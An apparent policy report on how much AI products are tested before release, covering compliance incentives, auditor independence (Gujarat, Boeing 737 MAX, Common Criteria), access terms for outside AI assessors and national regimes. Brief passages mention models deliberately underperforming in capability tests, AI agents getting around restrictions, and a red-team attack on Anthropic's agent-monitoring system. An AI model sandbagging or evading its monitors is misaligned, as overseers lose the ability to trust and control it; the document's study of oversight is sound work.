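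Under the lower maximum fine for smaller firms, a firm with a turnover of €50 million would risk at most €1.5 million, and the authorities would have to catch 85% of violations for compliance to be the cheaper option. Below a turnover of about €42 million, compliance would cost more than the fine even if the authorities caught every violation. A firm that small would probably have a smaller product that could do less harm and would cost less to test, and an order to withdraw the product could cost the firm more than the fine. Still, the cap on fines weakens the incentive to comply most for firms that could not pay much compensation either.

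### When inspectors see only the file

In the model so far, an inspector can tell 9 days of testing from 23. If the inspector can only check that the file is complete, a company with a complete file runs the same risk of a fine however long it tested. Because that risk doesn't change with the testing time *t*, it has no effect on the best *t*, so the company pays for the paperwork and still tests for 9 days.

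Paperwork can even reduce testing. If writing up the tests for the file raises the cost of each day of testing from €0.2 million to €0.25 million, the developer's best testing time falls from 9 days to 7.

Counting the days doesn't solve the problem either, because the company also chooses the tests. If it picks easy tests that it expects to pass, *k* might be 0.04 instead of 0.1. After 23 days of such tests, the defect has an 8% chance of surviving, the same as after 9 days of good ones. The logs would be genuine, so the inspector would find nothing wrong.

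An inspector can tell a well tested product from a poorly tested one by repeating some of the tests or running new ones. Autischer and colleagues, for example, found the main weakness of the emotion recognition system only by running it. In the invented example, if authorities retested one product in ten and recognised nine out of ten of the poorly tested ones among them, they would catch 9% of violations, just enough to make a €15 million fine effective.

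### Which company should the rule bind?

Many AI products have two developers. One builds a general-purpose model and the other adapts it, as the hiring-tool company does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe.

In the paper's basic model, safety is a single number, and the product's revenue is proportional to it. The model maker first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each one's cost grows with the square of its own contribution, and they share the revenue.

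With an equal split and the simplest values for costs and revenue, each company contributes 0.25 without any rule, so the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the model maker can stop contributing, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist then contributes all of the required 0.49, but only that much. Its profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, while the model maker's rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

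The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in every game of this type where both companies get part of the revenue. The effect is larger when the model maker gets most of the revenue.

Rules that bind both companies can have the opposite effect. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this result by agreement, because once the model maker had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, but only if it also binds their partners.

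A newer model casts doubt on the backfiring effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes several competing specialists that bargain with one model maker over its fees. Accidents cost the specialists money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In this model, a minimum standard for specialists never lowers safety, and it has no effect if it is weaker than what they would do anyway.

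Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost formula and lack of competition between specialists. Competing specialists generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. However, fiercer competition can shrink their profits so much that total spending on safety falls.

The model maker may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The specialists would gain from paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't lead to that. Requiring the model maker to do more safety work, or subsidising that work, can therefore help, unless the requirement is so strict that the company leaves the market.

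Both papers assume that companies either obey the rules or are certain to be punished, and Tsoy's covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. The papers differ on whether a weak rule for specialists does harm, but both support placing some duties on the model maker. This matters to the hiring-tool company because it has to vouch for a model it did not build.

### Why would a regulator enforce the rule?

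Enforcement costs money too, and *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when regulators can save that money by not enforcing. Its model has users, developers and regulators, who tend to copy their most successful peers. Even regulators that enforce nothing receive funding when people use AI.

In the basic model, a regulator spends resources on monitoring and on each punishment but gets nothing in return, so it always does better by not enforcing the rules. Developers then ignore them. More severe punishment doesn't help, because developers weigh a penalty by the chance that it will be imposed, and that chance is zero.

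Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch only sometimes helps. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop looking and unsafe products return. In some simulations this cycle never ends. A better solution is for users to refuse products overseen by regulators with a bad reputation, which makes a regulator's funding depend on its work. This led to safe products when enforcement cost 0.5 units and funding was 4, but it failed when enforcement cost 5.

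The model probably fits private auditors better than government inspectors, because public officials don't simply copy whichever colleague saves the most money. But a public authority can also enforce very little, as New York City did with its hiring law.

### Licences that only good products can afford

Regulators could also try to make the market unattractive to companies with bad products. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and may then earn an amount that depends on how its product does in tests.

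Suppose a developer pays a €1 million fee before the test and can earn at most €20 million from a licence. If no more than 5% of non-compliant products pass, the developer of such a product can expect to earn at most €1 million, which only covers the fee, so it gains nothing by applying. Compliant products pass more often, so their developers do gain. The regulator doesn't need access to the inside of the model, and the developers, who know most about their products, decide for themselves whether to apply.

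Singh and colleagues prove that such a system can work perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant products is also non-compliant. Mathematically, the set of non-compliant test results must be closed and convex.

A checklist usually breaks this condition. Suppose a hiring tool is allowed to make errors for at most 5% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones. One model has error rates of 8% for younger applicants and 1% for older ones, another has the reverse, and both fail. A company that picks one of them at random for each applicant gets 4.5% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. Applicants are arguably better off with the mixture, but a regulator that wanted to keep both models off the market has failed.

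The regulator can ban all such mixtures, but this also excludes some honest developers whose products give similar results. It can instead limit a weighted average across all groups, which solves the mathematical problem but may hide poor results for a small group. The EU AI Act is the kind of checklist that causes this difficulty, since it requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight, among other things.

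In an experiment with bird photographs, the licences separated a good model from a bad one. Most of the waterbirds in the training pictures were on water, so an ordinary model learned to rely on the background and could not earn back its entry fee of 15. A model trained to also do well on the unusual pictures reached the maximum of 250. This result depends on the regulator testing the products itself and including enough hard cases.

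### Rewards for exceeding the threshold

A fixed safety threshold gives companies no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) confirms this for its own model of regulation and proposes a contest as a remedy. Developers submit their products, and the regulator rejects any below the threshold. The regulator then pairs the rest at random and rewards the developer of the safer product in each pair, for example with a tax credit or a faster review next time.

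Every developer that takes part now has a reason to exceed the threshold, by an amount that depends on how much it values the reward. In one version of the model, a developer that must spend 50 to meet the threshold and values the reward at 20 spends about 55.5. Bornstein and colleagues report that, in simulations, the contest raised compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a threshold alone.

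The contest depends on a regulator that can measure safety independently and reduce it to one number. A regulator that relied on developers' documentation would reward the best-written documentation. In the model, spending more also always makes a product safer, but a real company could spend the money on practising for the regulator's test. A public authority might prefer to start with a product such as a hiring tool, for which it can keep a set of test applications secret, before trying to rank general-purpose models.

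### How often do self-declared goods fail?

The incentive models predict weak compliance where inspections are rare. Checks on ordinary goods in Europe find many failures. The European Commission published two sets of results in June 2026, *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* and *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks*. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* covers a 2025 customs operation, and Retail Insight Network reports on test purchases by the French consumer authority.

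| Goods | Number checked | Share that failed | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled toys | 88 | 60% in the laboratory, 81% including markings and instructions | Shops and online sellers in 13 countries |
| Toys and small electronics | 20,000 | More than half | Mainly four large online sellers |
| Goods from foreign marketplaces | Over 600 | 75%, with 46% also dangerous | Categories with a higher risk |
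| Gas appliances | 74 | 73% | Shops and online sellers in 13 countries |

Inspectors look where they expect to find problems, so these figures don't mean that most goods in Europe break the rules. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 toy models on sale come from careless sellers and 60% of them fail, while only 5% of the other 900 do. The overall failure rate is 10.5%, but if inspectors take 80% of their samples from the careless sellers, 49% of the samples will fail. The figures also count models instead of sales, so a toy that sold 50 units counts as much as one that sold a million.

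The results are also weak evidence on whether self-certification is to blame. Makers of radio-controlled toys can generally certify them without an outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. Gas appliances must be assessed by a notified body, yet the appliances failed about as often as the toys. Of the 74 appliances, 31 had performance problems, most often with safety at high temperatures, and another 23 lacked documents or markings. Some sellers may never have had their goods assessed at all, which is a failure of enforcement under either system. The French sample also included textiles and costume jewellery, which don't carry a CE mark.

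The checks are better evidence about deterrence. A laboratory can measure a toy's radio signal against fixed limits, yet 53 of the 88 toys exceeded them or failed related tests. By the time the European Commission published the results, authorities had banned sales of 22 products. Only 88 of the many thousands of toys on sale were tested, so the risk to any one manufacturer was probably far below the 8.5% in the invented example.

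### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for the EU AI Act differ widely, mainly because they count different things. The best-known dispute began in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. It relied on a study for the European Commission that put compliance costs at up to 17% of investment in an AI system.

The research institute CEPS, which led that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. The law doesn't add the cost of accuracy testing for a firm that already tests its product's accuracy.

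CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because most AI companies already had such a system. A maker of medical devices may already have one, but a new company with 60 employees is less likely to.

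Industry groups give higher figures. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, estimates that a high-risk system costs a small firm up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year after that. It also mentions studies with initial costs of €600,000. That number seems to come from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, listed in the references of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry-side opinion article in The Parliament Magazine. The study gave €300,000 a year for operations, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, which add up to €600,000. But the operations figure is a yearly cost rather than an initial one, and most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, need no certificate. Estimates also depend heavily on the method used, and a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives a range for small firms from €229,444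 to about €4 million.

For firms that do need a notified body, BSI (2025), a British-based certification company, lists a price of €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act. A ten-day assessment would cost €23,900 before other fees and the client's own preparation.

For general-purpose models, compliance costs look small relative to the total investment in a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put them at 0.07% to 1.34% of that investment, even under the strictest rules then proposed. The think tank favoured strict rules and made the estimate before lawmakers had agreed on the final text.

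Most of these estimates don't include a separate figure for testing. In the model, a fixed cost such as a quality management system can keep a small firm out of the market, but it doesn't lead firms that do enter to test for longer.

### What the models leave out

In the simple model, the company knows *p* and *k*, but nobody can look up these values for a new AI product. If the company believes that the chance of a serious defect is 10% when it is really 20%, it will test for 2 days instead of 9. Early tests can correct this mistake if they turn up more faults than expected and the company is willing to postpone the launch.

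The model also treats the company as one person who adds up costs, so it leaves out the professional standards of engineers and testers. Many of them would be ashamed to release a product they considered unsafe. Some people involved in OpenAI's testing complained to the press that they had too little time. Such standards can improve the tests at no extra cost, since a tester who wants to find faults will choose harder cases. The standards have less influence on the launch date, which managers usually set.

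Customers can do more, because they control the revenue. If contracts worth more than €1.27 million in profit depended on 23 days of good tests, the company in the example would run those tests even without the threat of a fine. But customers, like inspectors, have difficulty telling thorough testing from lengthy documentation. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, predicts that the market will reward trustworthy products only once buyers can see the evidence, compare it and use it to decide what to buy. Journalists may supply some of that information. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models them as observers who investigate developers and tell users which products are safe, so that users can refuse the others.

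Pressure from customers works best when the customers themselves are at risk. A hospital that buys a faulty scanner program may face lawsuits from its patients. An employer that buys a hiring tool will want it to find good workers, but may not care much about the suitable people it wrongly rejects as long as enough good applicants reach the interview.

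## Do outside assessors make testing more thorough?

Outside assessors can make testing much more thorough, but this depends on who chooses and pays them and on whether anyone checks their work. Gas appliances in the EU need approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body, yet inspectors found faults in them about as often as in toys that makers can certify themselves. The best evidence on what makes outside checks work comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

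### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the state of Gujarat began requiring factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

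Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
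- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system, and towards the end of the experiment the colleges repeated some readings there too. Auditors under the old rules had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures lay just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

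Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The factories also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the four researchers belong, reports this as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate by almost half, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

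The regulator approved the new rules for general use in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors at random.

The experiment compares outside auditors who depended on their clients with ones who didn't, and the dependent ones were close to useless. It doesn't compare outside audits with self-certification, because both groups of factories had outside auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had its own effect.

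The changes also work better together. A factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. When the factory chooses its auditors, they gain business by being lenient, even if someone occasionally checks them.

Rechecking doesn't have to be frequent, at least for assessors with many clients. If an auditor invented the readings at ten factories, and each factory had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was revisited.

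The task was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI because the colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same chimney with the same methods, and because the regulator was willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft type, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf as "authorized representatives". In ISO/IEC terms, this is first-party work with official status. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted an 18-month investigation. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that the FAA delegated 28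 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The aircraft contained new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down in certain conditions and could act on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

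Boeing had relevant evidence years earlier. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to. Another representative asked in 2016 whether pilots could cope if the software kept reactivating. Boeing reviewed the question and made minor adjustments, but the FAA didn't hear about it.

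Boeing and the FAA had organised the work in a way that discouraged such reports. Engineers with delegated powers used to deal directly with a contact at the FAA, but the newer system put Boeing managers and advisers in between. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to an inspector general's report quoted by World of Aviation, some engineers worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf.

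The committee's majority staff harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, and Boeing disputes their account of a 2013 meeting about how to describe the software to outsiders. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, agreed with them on the main weakness. The office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

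Delegation has a respectable record in aviation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although manufacturers approved most of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and review new and critical ones itself. That division is sensible, but the FAA delegated the new software too. A similar division would be hard to apply to advanced AI models, because the abilities that most need checking are usually the new ones.

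Taking the work back from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee independence either. When the FAA later tested pilots' reactions in a simulator to recertify the aircraft, Boeing improperly influenced the tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Security certificates and the limits of scope

A laboratory can be legally separate from the manufacturer and still test too little. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, an accredited laboratory tests the product and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet researchers have found serious weaknesses in certified products, including a PIN-entry device they defeated by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip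 onto a communication line.

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator, sorts the recurring problems into nine classes, including a poorly defined scope, missing evidence, faulty claims about encryption, and changes to the product after certification. Some only cause delay and expense, but others leave buyers with a certificate that means less than they think.

The laboratory examines only what the vendor specifies in a document. A vendor can leave out the features customers use most, or declare that some other system will handle logins. Each omission may be reasonable, but a few of them can leave little to test. The coffee pot whose standard covered only the cord had the same problem, but here the seller decides what gets tested. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, as the factories in Gujarat did.

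The tests do catch some false claims. A vendor may list twelve encryption options, and the evaluator may find that the device offers only nine. Vendors often copy such lists from an earlier product or a specification sheet, so the error can be innocent. Evaluators would miss it if they only reviewed documents, but they will notice it if they try every option on the device.

Evaluators find it hard to show that something failed for the right reason. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. AI testers have a similar difficulty when a model doesn't produce instructions for a weapon, because it may lack the knowledge, be refusing to share it or be deliberately underperforming.

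Patel can't say how often each failure occurs, and the first-hand experience behind the study comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. But the weakness in scope is clear from the rules themselves, and the American scheme has changed its rules to address it. Products under that scheme must now match the published requirements for their category exactly, which leaves vendors less room to choose an easy evaluation. However, an unusual product may not fit any category.

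### What an assessor of AI needs

Outside assessors of a general-purpose model usually get access through a contract with its developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from such contracts, so readers can compare what an assessor needs with what one large developer offers.

| Need | Reason | OpenAI's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Safeguards can hide what the model is able to do | Normally the version meant for release; versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, where the test requires them |
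| Internal results | They show where to look and whether the developer's claims hold up | Selected results, at least for GPT-5 |
| Time | Assessors have to design tests, fix them and repeat them | No stated minimum |
| Payment that doesn't reward leniency | Assessors may want the next contract | OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, never depending on the result; some decline |
| Right to publish | Outsiders otherwise learn only what the developer tells them | OpenAI must approve publications in writing |

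*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access for outside assessors. At the lowest, the assessor sends the model questions, reads its answers and receives minimal information about it. At the middle level, the assessor also sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each word, and receives substantial information about the model. At the highest, the assessor can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it and see comprehensive documentation. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in ability. Better access helps assessors find dangerous abilities that would otherwise stay hidden. It can also prevent false alarms, which gives developers a reason to grant it.

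OpenAI's terms are weakest on assessors' right to publish. The company says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and correct factual errors, but the contract extracts don't limit its approval to those grounds. They also treat the contract's terms and everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. An assessor who found a serious danger a week before launch could tell OpenAI but would need its permission to warn anyone else.

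Some of the contracts let researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version after release. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI models after OpenAI reviewed them, so the company does approve some reports. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI has ever refused one, or whether assessors soften their findings to avoid a refusal.

Outside assessors can also improve a test they don't run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review the method and results over several weeks. It changed its final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. This is modest evidence that outside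 review improved the test, though the assessors still had to rely on OpenAI to carry it out as described.

### METR and the government institutes

METR's best-known test estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Companies and the public can compare the results across developers. METR has also begun to examine the companies' own safeguards, which an assessor can't do by sending questions to a model.

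The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so they don't depend on developers' fees. OpenAI lists its work with them separately from its contracts with third-party assessors. Both have tested models before release by agreement with the developers.

These three organisations supply evidence, but the developer decides whether the model is ready, a decision the FAA makes for aircraft. A critical result can still influence the developer's decision, especially if it will appear in the system card, but if the developer rejects a warning, the assessor has few ways to take it further.

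### How much confidence can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety claims using non-public information. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which the best current practice already meets, as a baseline for the leading general-purpose models. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach level two, where auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.

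The levels mainly describe how deeply an auditor looks, and depth doesn't ensure an honest report. Boeing's authorized representatives had excellent access to the aircraft and its designers. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate conditions for independence:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the company.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.
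- People who move between auditors and AI companies wait for a set period first.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's.

They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would do for AI auditors what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but only if it repeats some of the auditors' tests as well as reading their files.

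Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would probably gain work if audits became standard. But the contributors also demand that somebody supervise the auditors, which makes the proposal more credible because supervision would put a burden on those organisations too.

### Assessors inside the company

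Testing a finished model from outside reveals little about how a company uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices with access similar to that of employees doing comparable work. The evaluators would check whether monitoring catches harmful actions by the company's own AI agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models behave as intended throughout development.

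METR has tried this twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

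The first trial is the stronger evidence, because one outsider found faults in three weeks that a well-staffed company had missed. The second shows that working on site doesn't determine what an assessor is allowed to see. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise is for a continuing arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company give evaluators any information they request or explain why it refuses. They want assessments to run continuously and evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and later perhaps to a government agency.

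Outside evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, and their findings could expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Employees also have to spend time answering questions, which delays other work. Standard contracts and a staff member who coordinates the visit can save some of that time.

Evaluators who spend months among the developer's staff may also start to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because auditors reported more truthfully when the incentives changed. Still, the risk of lost impartiality is a reason to rotate embedded evaluators and have another team repeat part of their work.

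### Enough people, enough knowledge and few enough leaks

Developers can reasonably object that there aren't enough qualified assessors. METR's first embedded assessment relied on one person, and the EU expects a shortage of notified bodies. Demand is about to grow because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. If every model had to wait for a small group of experts, good products would be delayed and the experts would have to rush their assessments.

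Low fees may explain some of the shortage of assessors. When Gujarat paid enough to cover a proper audit, more auditors applied than the experiment could use. People who can test advanced AI are much scarcer than people who can sample waste water, and AI companies compete to employ them, so higher fees would take longer to help. While assessors are scarce, they can concentrate on the riskiest products and repeat a sample of the developer's tests rather than all of them.

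Critics are also right that outsiders know the product less well. The FAA misunderstood the 737 MAX's software, and an assessor with a few days of access will miss things that a developer's engineers know. But the people at Boeing who understood the software didn't pass on what they knew, so their knowledge didn't protect passengers. Requiring developers to give assessors every safety-related test result, including the embarrassing ones, would do more to close this gap than a longer visit without that requirement. Outsiders also test assumptions that insiders have stopped questioning, as METR did at Anthropic.

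Leaks are a more serious concern for AI than for most products. An assessor who can retrain a model or study its safeguards learns information valuable to criminals, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design.

Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. They can limit each assessor to the information needed for the task, record what people open, and keep the most sensitive material on their own premises. Embedded evaluators, who work at supervised computers in the developer's office, are easier to control than those who connect from elsewhere. Confidentiality justifies limits on what assessors take away or publish about security, but it doesn't justify withholding an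 unfavourable safety result.

### When a second signature is worth having

The cases differ less in the assessors' skill than in their position.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Who checks the assessor | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Hardly anyone | The regulator, which distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw and a central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The regulator |
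| 737 MAX | Boeing | The FAA, whose findings often concerned paperwork | The FAA, if it hears of the result |
| Common Criteria | The vendor | A national body that reviews the laboratory's work | The same national body |
| Tests under OpenAI's terms | OpenAI | Nobody named in the terms | OpenAI |

An outside check adds most when the assessor can't lose business by reporting a failure and expects someone to repeat part of the work. The assessor must also be free to test what the developer left out, and the results must reach somebody who can delay or withdraw the product. Even a truthful report may change nothing if nobody with that power receives it. Factories in Gujarat, for example, cut their pollution mainly where an honest reading would have had serious consequences for them.

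For a hiring tool, a national authority could copy the Gujarat rules fairly closely. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a fund. The authority would draw an assessor by lot to test the tool on applications the developer had never seen, and a second laboratory would repeat one assessment in five. At BSI's daily rate, a ten-day assessment would cost about €24,000, and the repeats would add about €4,800 per product. The total is a lot for a company of 60 people, but far less than CEPS's estimate for setting up a quality management system.

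Repeat checks would have to work differently for the leading general-purpose models, because there are so few of them. If one in five assessments were repeated, an assessor who examines two models a year would have only a 36% chance of facing a repeat check that year. But with so few assessments, a second team could repeat the most important tests in every one. Developers could also improve their contracts with assessors without waiting for a law. For example, OpenAI could limit its right to approve what assessors publish to material that involves genuine secrets or security risks.

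## How do laws and agreements on advanced models set the amount of testing?

China sets how many questions a developer must put to a general-purpose model before release, and how many the model must handle correctly. The EU, California and New York let developers design their own tests, and their rules focus on what developers must document, publish or report. The US federal government tests some models itself, but only if the developer agrees.

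The rules also differ in which models they cover. The EU's strictest duties are for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. China's rules cover generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion, however small the model.

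| Regime | Who writes the tests | Minimum quantity | What triggers new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's launch assessment | The developer, using official categories, sizes and pass marks | Yes, for example 300 questions the model must refuse | A public launch or an important update |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | None | A new or substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | None | Much as in California |
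| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, to "the state of the art" | None, though the Code suggests 20 business days | A new model, or a change that undermines the last assessment |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | CAISI | None published | The developer supplies a model |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | US security agencies | Unknown, because the benchmark is secret | The developer asks for a review |
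| White House accord, September 2026 | The company | None | None stated |

The regimes differ just as much in what happens after the tests.

| Regime | What the developer must publish | Who can inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's launch assessment | No test results | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | No inspector, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
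| New York's RAISE Act | Its safety framework | A new state office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| CAISI agreements | Nothing | CAISI, within the agreement | None |
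| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Security agencies, if the developer gives access | None |
| White House accord | A roadmap for its safety controls | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | None |

### China's launch test

Since August 2023, Article 17 of China's interim measures on generative AI has required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in March 2024 to define what this assessment should contain. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard of the same name (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025.

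The national standard is formally a recommendation. But according to a guide by Tech Jack Solutions, regulators refer to the committee's standards when they enforce the AI rules, so a developer that ignored the standard would have to convince officials another way that it complies.

The developer checks its training data, writes several banks of test questions, runs the model on samples from them and reports the results to the regulator. The limits on refusals below come from the current standard, and the sampling figures for training data and ordinary answers come from the 2024 document.

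| What the developer checks | Minimum amount | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 samples | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to ordinary test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
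| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting separatism or spreading harmful rumours, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include risks to trade secrets, privacy and reputation, as well as inaccurate answers. The developer also keeps a list of forbidden keywords for the 17 political and discrimination risks, and updates it weekly.

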